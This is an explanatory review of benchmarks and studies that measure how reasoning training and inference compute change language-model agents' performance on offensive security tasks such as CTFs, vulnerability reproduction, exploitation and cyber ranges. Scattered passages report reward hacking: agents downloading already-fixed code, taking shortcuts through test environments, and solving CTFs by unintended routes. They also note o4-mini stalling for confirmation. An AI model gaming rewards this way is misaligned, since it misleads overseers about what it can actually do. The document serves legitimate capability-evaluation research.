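# How reasoning training and inference compute affect AI performance on offensive security tasks

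## Offensive tasks, reasoning models and inference compute

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems to find their weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission and before someone without permission does. Researchers have tested language models on this work since about 2023. AI companies and government institutes now test many new models too, because a model that can find a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. Scores have risen steeply. They depend on whether the developer trained the model to reason at length before it acts, and on how much computation the tester let it use on each attempt.

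### The agent loop

The earliest systems only gave advice. PentestGPT, for example, could suggest the next step of an authorised attack, but a person had to type the commands and paste back the results (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*). Current systems are agents that issue commands themselves, read the output and continue.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, wrote this loop down in a form that still fits most agents. At step t the model receives a memory m and produces a response r containing an action a, usually one shell command. The test environment runs the command, which moves the environment from one state s to the next and yields an observation o, the text on the screen. The next memory comes from the old memory, the response and the observation:

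- Act: r_t, a_t = Act(m_t)
- Execute: s_t, o_t = Execute(s_{t−1}, a_t)
- Update: m_{t+1} = Update(m_t, r_t, o_t)

Only the first line happens inside the model. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, handles the rest. It supplies tools, prompts, memory and checks, and it ends the loop when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit.

The Update line involves a choice about what to keep, which matters a lot on long tasks. The Cybench agent kept its initial prompt and its last three responses and observations, and dropped everything else. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) kept the whole trajectory (the full record of an attempt) until it passed 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then replaced the older part with a summary. This method, called compaction, lets an attempt continue past the context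 window, the most text a model can take in at once.

### Four kinds of task

Testers use four kinds of task, which run roughly from short to long, though the hardest puzzles take skilled people longer than many real bugs do.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a puzzle in which the solver recovers a hidden string, the flag. Most come from hacking competitions, in categories such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). For example, a task might provide an encrypted text file and the homemade cipher program that encrypted it. The agent succeeds if it submits the flag from the original text, and scoring only requires comparing the two strings. Cybench rates the difficulty of each of its 40 tasks by how long the first human team to solve it took in competition, from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes.

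*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, using 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The agent receives the code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. For example, if an image viewer crashes on a picture with an impossible width, the agent must produce a picture that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Checking both versions excludes inputs that trigger some other bug. Triggering the flaw this way shows only that it exists. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report, according to an earlier estimate cited in the paper.

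Exploitation turns a flaw into a concrete security effect. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an input that already triggers a flaw, and the agent must use it to run code with rights it should not have. As proof, the agent again submits a flag, this time one that its own account cannot access. For instance, an agent with a guest account in a sealed test container submits a random string from a file that only the administrator can open. The string is practically impossible to guess, so a correct submission shows that the agent got past the protection. A second model then reads the trajectory to check that the agent used the intended flaw and not an easier one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 instances and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, within two hours per instance.

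The last kind is the cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent must chain many steps to reach a goal. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests frontier models, built ranges because even expert-level CTF tasks test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across several machines. In a simulated company, for example, the goal might be to open a dummy document on the last of five machines, and an agent that only gets as far as the third machine earns partial credit. The institute's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. The institute noted that, as of July 2026, its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so success there was easier than in a well-guarded network.

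Human working time gives a common scale for tasks of such different lengths. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take far more or less time than the expert.

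### What reasoning training changes

A reasoning model is a language model that learned, mostly through reinforcement learning (training by reward), to write out a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. OpenAI (2024) described its o1 series this way in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. It wrote that the models learn through training to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. These skills are very relevant to an agent that has to notice when a line of attack isn't working and pick another.

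Asking an ordinary model for a plan is a weaker measure than reasoning training. The Cybench scaffold already had every model write a reflection, a plan and a thought before each command, and ordinary models complied. A prompt can produce the form of deliberation without changing the model's parameters, whereas reasoning training changes them by giving the model practice in spotting errors partway through a chain of thought and acting on them.

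Letting an ordinary model run longer is different from training it to reason. With extra turns, the model can run more commands and read more output, which helps if the missing information is in that output. It helps much less if the model misreads every error message. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from tests of two open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), Gemma and Qwen, with thinking switched on and off. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma averaged 18 turns with thinking and 109 without, and one run lasted 786 turns. The runs without thinking included 2,757 attempts to edit a file, and the agent kept retrying even though 95.4% of them failed. The gap was much smaller for Qwen. None of this was security work, and switching off thinking doesn't change a model's training, so the case illustrates the difference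 but doesn't measure what the training contributes.

Long runs can go wrong in reasoning models too. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt 500 coding problems four times each and ranked the four runs by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while the most expensive runs showed more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Some of that is because a run that hits problems goes on longer, so a high token count is poor evidence of deep thought.

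### Where the compute goes

Developers spend training compute once, before any test, and no test budget includes it. Inference compute is all the computation spent while a model works on a task, usually counted in tokens, and a tester can add more of it in several places:

- **Thinking before each action.** Many models have a reasoning-effort setting for this. In their experiments outside security, McFadyen and colleagues set it high and capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call to the model.
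- **More actions in one attempt.** Here the limit is the token budget, the cap on all input, output and reasoning tokens in the attempt. The security data that McFadyen and colleagues used had caps of 50 million tokens for each CTF attempt and 100 million for each attempt at The Last Ones.
- **More attempts.** The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a task one time in five has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in twelve.

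*Context Scaling* (2026) usefully distinguishes thinking from acting. Thinking longer lets a model do more with the evidence it already has, whereas acting brings in new evidence. For example, a model cannot determine which version of a program a server is running by thinking alone, but it may be able to find out with one command. If a model already has all the relevant source code, it may only need to think.

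A hypothetical example shows how the tokens in an attempt are divided. The agent starts with a 3,000-token prompt and works for 40 turns. In each turn, it writes 250 tokens of thinking, 200 of commands and 50 of plain remarks. Each command before the final submission returns 1,000 tokens of output. The scaffold feeds the whole history back to the model at every turn.

| Use of tokens | Tokens | Share |
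|---|---:|---:|
| Thinking | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Commands | 8,000 | 0.6% |
| Remarks | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| Prompt and tool output, read for the first time | 42,000 | 3.2% |
| Earlier text, read again | 1,248,000 | 95.3% |
| Total | 1,310,000 | |

This imbalance is realistic. In measurements by Yuan and colleagues, thinking made up 29% to 68% of reasoning models' output, and commands made up much of the rest. Total input averaged 54 to 560 times the output, depending on model and task, but newly added input was only 1.5 to 7.3 times the output. The remaining input was text the models had already read. Providers charge far less for text they have already processed and stored, but Bai and colleagues found that re-reading was still the largest cost at every stage of Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding runs.

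In this invented example, different ways of using more inference compute also add very different numbers of tokens. Doubling the thinking in every turn raises the total to about 1.5 million tokens. A second attempt from scratch raises it to 2.6 million. Doubling the number of turns raises it to 5 million, because the model re-reads a longer history at each new turn. The size of a token budget is therefore a poor measure of how much thinking the model did.

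McFadyen and colleagues distinguish three ways extra compute can improve performance. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve at all, counting only tasks it solves in at least two independent attempts, to exclude flukes. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many tokens a solution takes. An average success rate mixes reach with reliability and omits efficiency.

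### The starting point in 2024

Zhang and colleagues ran eight models on Cybench, with one attempt per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-4o 12.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview, the only reasoning model of the eight, solved 10%, the same as Claude 3 Opus. No model solved a task that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 11 minutes, unless the testers broke the task into guided steps. With guided steps, o1-preview got the largest share of steps right (46.8%, against 43.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but it solved no more whole tasks than it had without them.

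Zhang and colleagues attribute the ceiling to missing "insights", the ideas that take experts time to find. On the hardest task, no model could carry out the attack even after a hint about the technique. They may well be right, but the test also limited each attempt to 15 steps, with at most 6,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output per step. That allows 120,000 tokens per attempt, about 1/400 of the later 50-million-token cap. For o1-preview, the testers raised the output limit to 32,768 tokens because it often returned nothing at 2,000. With limits like these, the score can't distinguish a missing insight from too little room to look for one.

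OpenAI's own tests of o1, in the system card of September 2024, were more generous, allowing 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred CTF tasks and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. A near-final o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 2.5% of the professional ones. The final version solved 43.0%, 0% and 7.3%, respectively. Most of the solutions were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen.

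In its o1 system card, OpenAI called planning and backtracking historic bottlenecks for AI in offensive security. It found the o1 models better than GPT-4o at splitting a task into parts and revising a failed plan, but they still sometimes executed good ideas badly, stuck with a failing strategy or missed the key insight. In a joint US and UK government test, the full o1 model solved 45% of 40 public challenges, against 35% for the best model it was compared with, according to NIST, the US standards agency. This is a modest advantage of four tasks, and NIST warned that smaller differences could fall within the margin of error.

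Since then, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on Cybench. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with safeguards disabled, solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the range and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

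The rise on Cybench from 17.5% to 94.1% reflects several changes at once. The models are newer and have had reasoning training, but the test also changed. Kassianik and colleagues used 39 of the tasks and a different scaffold, allowed three submissions per attempt, and set the limit in dollars ($2.10 per attempt). GPT-5.5 made an average of 21 tool calls per attempt, more than the 15 steps allowed in 2024. The open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% with an average of 145 calls, and under the 2024 limit it would have run out of steps about a tenth of the way through. Interpreting a rise like this requires knowing how much reasoning training and inference compute each add to an agent's performance, and which of its failures they remove.

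## Comparing the same model with and without reasoning

The most direct way to measure the effect of reasoning is to run the same model twice on the same tasks, changing only how much it reasons. Many published claims rely on weaker evidence, such as comparisons between two models built on the same base model or between an old model and its successor. The more the two models differ in other ways, the harder it is to attribute a gap in their performance to reasoning.

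### Three designs, from cleanest to weakest

The cleanest design is an effort comparison, which runs one model at several reasoning-effort settings. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) did this on exam questions, terminal tasks and software engineering. It changed effort through each provider's own control, kept the tasks, prompts and scaffold the same, and counted the reasoning tokens in the cost. The model's parameters are identical at every setting, so a difference in performance can't come from a difference in learned knowledge.

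Testers have to check that the reasoning setting works. Before comparing scores, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that revive old software, confirmed that the setting reached the provider and that all five effort levels produced different requests.

The limit on each attempt also biases the comparison. A cap on the number of commands favours high reasoning effort, because the agent can think more without giving up any commands. A cap on total tokens penalises high effort, because thinking leaves fewer tokens for acting. For example, an agent that thinks for 2,000 tokens before each command would use 200,000 tokens on thinking alone over 100 commands. If the tester capped total tokens at 200,000, the agent would run out before its hundredth command.

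Comparing the same model at different reasoning settings doesn't measure what reasoning training adds, because the model has had that training at every setting. With thinking switched off, it may do worse than a model that never learned to rely on thinking, and a very low score at the lowest setting can exaggerate the value of reasoning.

A training comparison comes closer to answering that question, because it compares two models with the same base, only one of which had reasoning training. But developers rarely release two versions that differ in nothing else. For example, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers both DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model of the same size, but notes that this version of R1 also hallucinates less and has better support for calling tools. Either improvement could help an agent even without longer reasoning.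 The reasoning model also usually writes more tokens per attempt, so a training comparison mixes the effects of training and inference compute.

Comparing two different models, typically an old one and a new one, is the weakest design, because size, training data and behavior can all change along with reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' CyberGym results, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, reproduced 9.4% of the 1,507 vulnerabilities. The reasoning model o4-mini, with a version date only two days later, reproduced 2.5%. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning hurts, because o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation when nobody was there to answer, and it is also one of OpenAI's small models.

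Newer models aren't reliably better either. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai et al., 2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles with the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7's solve rate was 10.6 percentage points higher than Opus 4.5's, but GPT-5.4's was 5.8 points lower than that of the older GPT-5. A tester estimating the benefit of a year of reasoning training would therefore get a different answer depending on which company's models they compared.

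### Effort comparisons on real vulnerabilities

Wang and colleagues ran four models with and without thinking on 300 randomly chosen CyberGym tasks. All runs used OpenHands, a general coding scaffold, with at most 100 steps. GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% of the flaws at minimal reasoning effort and 22.0% at high effort, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open-weight Qwen3-235B improved only modestly.

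The jump was larger on a harder test, *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Its 100 tasks are built from real flaws in 53 open-source projects, but the agent doesn't get the source code. It receives two compiled versions of a program, one from before a security fix and one from after, and has to work out what the fix repaired. An attacker might do the same when some users have not yet installed an update.

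CyberBinGym scores two outcomes. The agent gets credit for recovering the vulnerability if its input passes the same kind of two-version check as in CyberGym. It gets credit for exploiting the vulnerable program if it reads a secret string from a separate victim machine, whether or not it passed the first check. The researchers read the trajectories of apparent exploits and rejected any in which the agent had taken a shortcut, such as reaching the string through the test environment itself.

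For the effort comparison, they ran GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold on 20 of the tasks, once without reasoning and once at the maximum setting:

| | No reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vulnerabilities recovered | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Working exploits | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Average cost per task | $2.33 | $31.42 |
| Average time per task | 22 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |

In one task that Wijayadi and colleagues describe, the agent with maximum reasoning traced the flaw to a particular message handler, confirmed it and built an exploit. Without reasoning, the agent spent its effort fuzzing an unrelated part of the program (feeding it large numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes). It never reached the flawed code, and it submitted an input it hadn't validated.

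Reasoning seems to have helped the agent aim its search, but this pair of runs doesn't separate that effect from problems with the tools. The researchers warn that tool calls timed out during the run without reasoning and used up part of it. They also say that failures in tool use contributed to the overall difference. A tester could check how much by rerunning the affected tasks with longer timeouts.

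In another run on the same 20 tasks at maximum reasoning, the researchers withheld the repaired version of the program, which normally points the agent towards the flaw. The agent still recovered 11 of the 20 vulnerabilities, compared with 6 for the agent that had the repaired version but no reasoning. Reasoning may therefore have helped more than the repaired version did, although the difference could easily be due to chance with so few tasks (two-sided p = 0.20 on the test explained next).

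### What 20 tasks can show

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to judge small counts like these. It gives a p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the setting made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

Take the exploits. There were 40 attempts in total, 20 at each setting, and five of them succeeded. If effort made no difference, those five successes would fall at random among the 40 attempts. The probability that all five land in the maximum-reasoning group is

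C(20,5) / C(40,5) = 15,504 / 658,008 ≈ 0.024

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, with all five in the group without reasoning, which doubles the figure to 0.047. For recovered vulnerabilities, 24 of the 40 attempts succeeded, and the two-sided p-value for a split of 6 and 18 is about 0.0002.

So the gain in recovery is very unlikely to be luck, while the gain in exploits only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. With four exploits instead of five, the p-value would have been 0.11.

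McNemar's test suits this matched design better than Fisher's test, which assumes the two groups attempted different tasks. It uses only the tasks whose outcomes differed between the two settings and tests whether they favour one setting. For exploits there are five such tasks, and all five favour reasoning. If effort made no difference, each task would be equally likely to favour either setting, and the probability of all five favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, which is above the significance threshold. The recovery result is still clearly significant. With maximum reasoning the model failed only two tasks, so at most two can have favoured the run without reasoning, and the p-value is at most about 0.004.

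Neither test measures the size of the effect. The exact 95% confidence interval for the exploit rate is 0% to 17% without reasoning and 9% to 49% with it. These results are compatible with a gain of a few percentage points or of more than 40.

Results also vary by luck, since the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times on each of 20 tasks, possibly the same ones. Individual runs recovered the vulnerability 68.3% of the time and exploited it 11.7% of the time. That is between two and three exploits per 20 tasks, compared with five in the maximum-reasoning run. If that run had produced only three, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.23. The maximum-reasoning run may have been lucky, and running each setting several times would show whether it was.

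The comparison also doesn't show that reasoning is the best use of the money. Both settings had the same nominal limit of 1,000 calls to the model, but a run with maximum reasoning cost more than 13 times as much as one without reasoning. The experiment didn't test spending the same amount on repeated runs without reasoning, so it is unclear how far those would have closed the gap. The runs without reasoning cost less per recovered vulnerability, about $8 against $35, but they produced no exploits.

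### The same base with and without reasoning training

Shanghai AI Lab's Cybench results include two comparisons of models with and without reasoning training. One is between Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model Alibaba built on Qwen2.5, and the other is between DeepSeek V3 and R1. The lab also ran three models with thinking switched on and off. Every model attempted each of the 40 tasks once, with at most 30 messages (15 rounds of interaction) and three submissions. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the published percentages can easily be converted to numbers of tasks solved. The last column gives the two-sided p-value from Fisher's test.

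| Comparison | Without reasoning | With reasoning | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B (training) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 (training) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking off and on) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking off and on) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking off and on) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 1.00 |

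QwQ solved four times as many tasks as Qwen2.5-32B, but the difference is only three tasks. Shanghai AI Lab cites the three Qwen pairs as "compelling evidence" that reasoning improves performance on CTF tasks. That is too strong for any single pair, since none shows a difference close to statistical significance. The better evidence is that the reasoning model solved more tasks in all five pairs, with 32 solves in total against 15. This evidence is weakened because the five pairs share the same 40 tasks and three of them come from one developer.

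The lab also gave the models multiple-choice tests of security knowledge. QwQ did about as well as Qwen2.5-32B on CyberMetric (88.2% against 88.0%) and worse on SecEval (66.8% against 71.0%), so greater security knowledge probably doesn't explain why QwQ solved more puzzles. The DeepSeek pair is harder to interpret because R1 outscored V3 by five points on CyberMetric and nine on OpsEval, a test of IT operations.

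### Why the gain varies so much

Some of the variation comes from how well a model performs without thinking. On CyberGym, GPT-5 scored 7.7% at minimal effort, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9% on the full benchmark with thinking off. GPT-5 may have relied on its chain of thought for work that Claude did in its ordinary output, such as planning the next command. If so, GPT-5's rise to 22.0% with more reasoning partly reflects how poorly it performs when it can't plan in its chain of thought.

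Wang and colleagues gave both Claude models a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens, while GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting. These Claude models also thought only after a user message, not after tool output, so the researchers disabled tool use for the Claude comparison. This presumably refers to the provider's built-in tool interface, since an agent that couldn't run commands at all would be unlikely to succeed on CyberGym. Command output could then arrive as ordinary messages, which Claude could think about. The modest gain therefore reflects a small thinking budget, and Claude might have gained more from a larger one.

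A model also can't improve on tasks it already solves. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Claude Opus 5 received full marks on two tasks at every effort level, while the cost of one rose from $1.00 at low effort to $4.37 at extra-high. The paper rightly doesn't conclude from this that effort doesn't matter. Comparing effort levels had also helped the researchers find two defects in the program that checked the answers, because the same failures appeared at all five settings.

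*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) found that higher reasoning made little difference in a much larger experiment. The experiment used 16 CTF challenges written in Python, each in 24 versions including the original. The new versions had renamed variables, useless extra code, misleading comments or heavy obfuscation, but the same underlying solution. Each model attempted every version five times, for 1,920 attempts per setting.

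Each setup's score is how often it would beat another randomly chosen setup on the same version of a puzzle, with ties counted as half a win. Moving from default to high reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 46.4% to 52.4%. Kimi K2 barely changed, Qwen 3 Max fell by about a point, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60.4% to 56.1%. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini, the 90% confidence intervals of the two settings don't overlap, so both changes look real on these tasks. But there were only 16 underlying puzzles, and another 16 might give a different ranking.

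Two features of this experiment probably held the gains down. The researchers deliberately chose puzzles that leading models could already solve, and the tested models solved the original versions 98% of the time. They also capped every attempt at 200,000 total tokens. Agents hit that cap in 97.9% of failed attempts, so thinking left them fewer tokens for undoing the obfuscation. The largest gains come from CyberGym and CyberBinGym, which capped steps or calls instead. The type of cap is a plausible reason for the difference, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the tasks and models also differ.

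*Reveree* shows a similar pattern. Benkraouda and colleagues varied effort on a subset of their harder puzzles, again with a budget on each attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 51.7% at low effort, 48.3% at high and 44.8% at extra-high. Those rates match 15, 14 and 13 solves out of 29 puzzles, or twice as many out of 58, so the decline is only two or four puzzles and could easily be due to chance.

If the decline is real, it could be because more thinking per step leaves money for fewer steps. In the wider study, 85% of Opus's failures came from running out of budget, and a larger budget turned about four of 28 such failures into successes. OpenAI's Codex model almost never ran out, because it usually gave up first, and it improved from 24.1% to 34.5% at its highest setting. GPT-5 fits the explanation less well, because it often ran out of budget too, yet it rose from 36.4% to 43.6%. Both OpenAI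 models did worse at medium effort than at their baseline, so comparing only two settings could have shown a gain or a loss, depending on which two.

Feedback from the environment may also matter. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, the score of the open-weight model GLM-5.1 rose steadily with effort only when the agent received feedback.

These explanations don't rule out the possibility that longer reasoning itself harms performance. Researchers use the term inverse scaling for cases where accuracy falls instead of rising as some resource grows. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models do worse as they spend more compute on reasoning. They were concerned that training might inadvertently encourage models to use extra compute in the wrong way. Earlier research had found a similar problem in larger models,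 whose added capacity went into bad habits such as relying on misleading cues.

The researchers designed these tasks to make longer thinking hurt performance, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does in security work. Honarvar and colleagues looked for the effect in their CTF experiment because earlier work had linked it to distracting information, and their altered puzzles were full of useless code. They concluded that their results did not appear to confirm the effect.

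Long thinking can also hurt performance indirectly, by filling the context window. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can train other language models, found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best at medium effort. High effort used almost twice as many tokens, which forced the agent to summarise its earlier work more often, and the researchers believe this caused the weaker results. The later GPT-5.3 Codex did better at high effort than at medium, even though high effort used 2.8 times as many tokens. The best setting for one model may be wrong for its successor, so testers need to repeat the comparison for each new model.

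## Training models to reason about security tasks

Comparing a model's scores before and after training can show what the training contributes, which effort comparisons can't. Some researchers have trained small open-weight models on security tasks and reported both scores. Several used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program decides whether each attempt succeeded. Developers of reasoning models use the same method on mathematics and code.

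### How attempts become training

One round of this training has four steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 for the right flag and 0 for anything else.
3. The training software compares each score with the average of the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

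A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1. It turns each reward r_i into an advantage A_i, which sets the direction and strength of the push:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here mean(r) and sd(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of eight attempts captures the flag, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The successful attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each failed attempt has (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. If four of the eight succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives rare successes more weight. Some developers, including Xiaomi in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), skip the division. In the first example, the successful attempt would then get 0.875 and each failure −0.125.

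If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so the software has to set the advantages to zero or skip the group. Either way, the model learns nothing from the task. Xiaomi discards these groups.

A group of attempts is useful only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. This is 57% if the model solves the task one time in ten, 8% if it solves it one time in a hundred, and 0.8% if it solves it one time in a thousand.

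Li ran into this problem with a 3-billion-parameter model in *CyAgent*, a Stanford student project. Li trained the model on the first guided step of a Cybench task, using a related method that compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of a group average. None of about 80 attempts earned a reward. Li then rewrote the prompt to focus on that step, but none of roughly 350 further attempts earned a reward either. The agent had often run every command it needed, but then ran another instead of answering. A reward for correct answers can't teach a model to stop and answer if it never does so during training.

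### Why flags suit this method and long intrusions don't

Training may require scoring many thousands of attempts, so the scoring method must be accurate, use little compute, and give the same attempt the same score every time. Comparing a submitted flag with the correct one meets all three conditions.

Vulnerability reproduction is harder to score. Xiaomi's developers argue that CyberGym's two-version check makes a poor training reward, because an incomplete fix can make it reject a correct input and unrelated code changes can alter the result. They instead required a crash of the expected type in the expected place. They also rejected language-model judges, whose verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

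Even a perfect flag check shows only that the agent obtained the flag. If the environment leaks the answer, training rewards the agent for finding the leak. Xiaomi saw this in its coding tasks, where agents downloaded newer versions of a program that already contained the fix they were supposed to write. After several rounds of closing such leaks, confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts.

A long intrusion with a reward only at the end is a much worse fit for this kind of training. If an agent must complete 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it finishes 3.4% of its attempts, and about a quarter of groups of eight attempts contain a success. With an 80% chance at each step, those figures fall to 0.08% and 0.6%.

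The reward also doesn't show which steps were good. An agent that completes 31 steps and fails the last one gets the same reward of zero as an agent that fails on the first step. In a successful attempt, basic GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote, including its mistakes.

Partial credit would help, but it requires a definition of progress. *Minerva* (2026), which trains models to analyse threat reports for defenders, can award partial credit because its answers have a known structure, such as a broad attack technique and a narrower one within it. By contrast, an intrusion may have several valid routes. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) wanted to reward intermediate progress but had no reliable way to check it across different kinds of weakness.

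The researchers tried a bonus for succeeding in fewer rounds. Success on held-out practice tasks peaked at 90% and fell to 75% by the end of training. With the main reward, which was for success alone, it peaked at 88% and ended at 83%. Agents trained with the bonus often tried familiar exploits before seeing any evidence for them. With 100 runs per setting, the final eight-point gap could be due to chance, but adding the bonus to a different reward also lowered success by eight points.

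### Scores before and after training

*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small reasoning model in two stages of reinforcement learning. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) trained an ordinary model on cryptographic puzzles. Normann and colleagues trained a model for privilege escalation, which means getting from an ordinary account to full control of a machine. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and then reinforcement learning.

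Two further experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used simulated trajectories, with one language model playing the contestant and another playing the computer. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), by the same team, used trajectories from working puzzles, keeping only those that captured the flag.

| Experiment | Base model | Test | Before | After |
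|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | AutoPenBench, best of 3 attempts | 3.0% | 24.2% |
| Kong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Cybench, best of 3 attempts | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Easy cryptographic puzzles, best of 8 attempts | 10% or 35% | 88% |
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 12 privilege-escalation scenarios, 10 runs each | 40.8% | 93.3% |
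| Zhuo and colleagues, *Cyber-Zero* | Qwen3-32B | 323 CTF tasks from three benchmarks | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | The same 323 tasks | 22.0% | 31.9% |

Kong and colleagues first tested whether general reasoning was enough for security tasks by running Qwen3-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking. Thinking did not change any model's score on Cybench. On the 33 penetration-testing tasks of AutoPenBench, Qwen solved one fewer task with thinking, Claude solved two fewer and Gemini solved three more. These differences are too small to show whether thinking helps or hurts, but the results gave the researchers a reason to try training models for security tasks.

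In the first stage, the model learned from expert walkthroughs and earned a reward when its next command matched the expert's. In the second, it worked on live CTF puzzles. Most of its reward came from capturing the flag, with small rewards for commands that ran and penalties for commands that failed. The base model had already been trained to reason, so the experiment measures what security practice adds to that training.

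The trained model solved eight AutoPenBench tasks, and the base model solved one. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.016 if the trained model still solved the base model's one task, and 0.039 if it didn't. On Cybench, the trained model solved six tasks and the base model solved three, which gives a p-value of at least 0.25. Training also cut total token use on Cybench by 31%, so the higher score didn't come from longer attempts.

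Kong and colleagues call both training stages critical. The model solved three AutoPenBench tasks when trained with either stage alone and eight when trained with both. This suggests that combining the stages helps, but even in the most favourable case the p-value for the difference is 0.06.

The result on cryptographic puzzles is harder to interpret because the paper gives two baselines. Muzsai and colleagues report a starting score of 35% in their introduction, but their results table implies 10%. The 10% matches the untrained model's score on puzzles of all difficulties, whereas the trained model's 88% is for easy puzzles only. The fairer baseline may therefore be 35%, which makes the gain 53 points rather than 78. The trained model was also unreliable, solving only 24% of the puzzles in at least five of its eight attempts.

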